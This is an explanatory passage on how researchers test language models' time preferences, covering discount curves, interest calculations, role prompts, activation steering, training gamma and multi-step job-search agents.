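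Emotional state is another source of variation. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards sadness and had them choose between a payment today and a larger one later. A sensible chooser should wait more often as the extra payment rises relative to the delay, but several of the steered models didn't do this consistently. Since the sooner payment was always available today, these choices can't show a preference reversal either.

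### Whose preference the test measures

Some of a language model's answers may come from a present-value calculation, in which case they reflect the interest rate it assumes rather than a time preference. A person who can save and borrow at 5 per cent a year should take whichever sum has the higher present value at that rate, however impatient they are, because they can then save or borrow to spend the money when they like. GPT-4's explanations in Goli and Singh's study often mentioned investment and opportunity cost. But no ordinary interest rate is close to 119 per cent, so a correct calculation can't be the whole explanation.

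A model can produce a hyperbolic curve by calculating simple interest. With compound interest at an annual rate r, the discount weight after t years is 1/(1 + r)^t, which is exponential. With simple interest, it is 1/(1 + rt), which is the hyperbolic formula with k equal to r. At 20 per cent a year, $1,000 now is worth as much as $2,488 in five years with compound interest, or $2,000 with simple interest. If the model answers with only a letter, the tester can't tell whether a hyperbolic curve reflects a human-like preference or the use of simple interest as a shortcut.

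A model may instead imitate what people have written about such choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes conversations in which a model chooses between 20 cents in four weeks and progressively smaller sums in one week. One model took the sooner payment at 17 cents but switched to the later one at 16, which implies a k between 0.009 and 0.013 a day. Its explanation was that people weigh time against value, "often exhibiting hyperbolic discounting". In another answer, the model justified its own switch by what humans tend to value. These explanations came after the choices and may not describe how the model made them, but they show that the model had learned the expected human pattern.

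The prompt can also give the model a role. In Goli and Singh's tests, GPT sometimes responded that it had no preferences because it was an AI language model. To avoid such responses, they added a prewritten reply before each question in which the model agreed to act as a survey participant. Their results therefore describe the model's answers in that role. Bini and colleagues tested two roles across all their preference questions, most of which concerned risk rather than time. Telling models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points, and telling them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by about the same amount.

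The best evidence that choices reflect something inside the model comes from Rios-Sialer and colleagues' work on Qwen3-4B. They located parts of the network that affected its choice between short-term and long-term options. They then added a pattern of numbers to the network's internal signals while it was running. At the strongest usable setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The model therefore has an internal signal that influences these choices, but this doesn't show that it has a single discount function, and its failure with deadlines is evidence against one.

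These interpretations predict different results when the tester changes the question.

| If the answers come from | Change to the question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| An interest calculation | State a rate of 2 or 20 per cent | The indifference point moves to match |
| Memory of a textbook example | Use unusual sums and delays | The apparent reversal disappears |
| A role | Ask on behalf of a user, an investor or a typical person | The discount curve differs by role |
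| A stable preference of the model | Change the language, order and wording | The discount curve stays the same |

Imitation in a broader sense is harder to rule out. A model learns its habits from human text, so a human-like discount curve could be an imitation and still guide everything the model does. Whether the curve is imitated matters for predicting the model's behaviour only if the curve disappears when the situation no longer resembles a survey. A designer who wants financial advice from the model should test that advice directly, because the advice should depend on the user's interest rate and needs.

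### Why the training gamma doesn't settle the question

In language-model training, gamma discounts reward per token or turn, not per day. The phrases "in 30 days" and "in 365 days" take about the same number of tokens to write, and so do the answers A and B, so a gamma of 0.99 per token discounts the reward for both answers about equally. The $150 in the question isn't part of the return. The model's reward is the rating of its answer, so if raters prefer answers that recommend waiting, training teaches the model to recommend waiting whether gamma is 0.99 or 1.

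Gamma could still affect the choice indirectly. A gamma below 1 can favour shorter answers, which leave less room for reasoning. But reasoning makes some models more patient and others less, so a designer can't predict from gamma alone which effect it would have.

Gamma is more closely connected to a model's time preferences if developers train the model as an agent in a simulated business and reward it for profit at each turn. Gamma then affects how much the agent invests for later turns. The designer still has to know how long a turn lasts, because a gamma of 0.99 per turn gives a payment one year away a weight of 0.026 if each turn is a day and 0.89 if each turn is a month. An agent trained with daily turns may also behave differently when its turns become months.

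### Agents that act over many steps

In a task with many steps, a model reveals its patience by what it does rather than by answering a survey. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, include a job search in their study of model preferences. In a simple version of such a task, the agent receives one wage offer per period, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. It can accept the offer and earn that wage forever, or earn nothing this period and see another offer. A patient agent should hold out for a higher wage. The lowest wage it should accept, w, satisfies

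w = γ/(1 - γ) × (100 - w)²/200

where (100 - w)²/200 is the average amount by which the next offer exceeds w, counting lower offers as zero. With gamma at 0.9, the agent should accept any wage above about 63, and with gamma at 0.99, any wage above about 87.

Poor planning can look like impatience here. Suppose an agent has a gamma of 0.99 but assumes that it will have to accept the next offer. If the average offer is 50, it accepts anything above 49.5. A tester who assumed perfect planning would conclude that its gamma was about 0.80. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by fitting discounting and limited planning as separate parts of one model of behaviour. That model also allows for random mistakes and for a habit of repeating the previous action. A fixed discount factor alone can't reproduce the behaviour of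 an agent that looks one step ahead on some decisions and further on others, as some agents may.

The ability to plan and learn varies a lot between models. *EconEvals* (2025) gives language-model agents 100 periods to learn a business task, such as setting prices in a changing market. Newer models generally scored higher. In the easiest version of the pricing task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview usually anticipated changes in the market, while GPT-5 adapted its prices much less effectively. An agent that ignores future demand in such a task may not have noticed the pattern, in which case its choices are weak evidence of how it values later profit.

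A tester can check for this by offering the same agent a choice that needs no planning. In the job search, that could be a wage of 60 starting now or a wage of 80 starting five periods later. The later wage is worth 80 × 0.99^5, or about 76, to an agent with a gamma of 0.99, but only about 26 with a gamma of 0.80. If the agent chooses the later wage but accepts a wage of 50 in the search, its planning is more likely at fault than its discounting.
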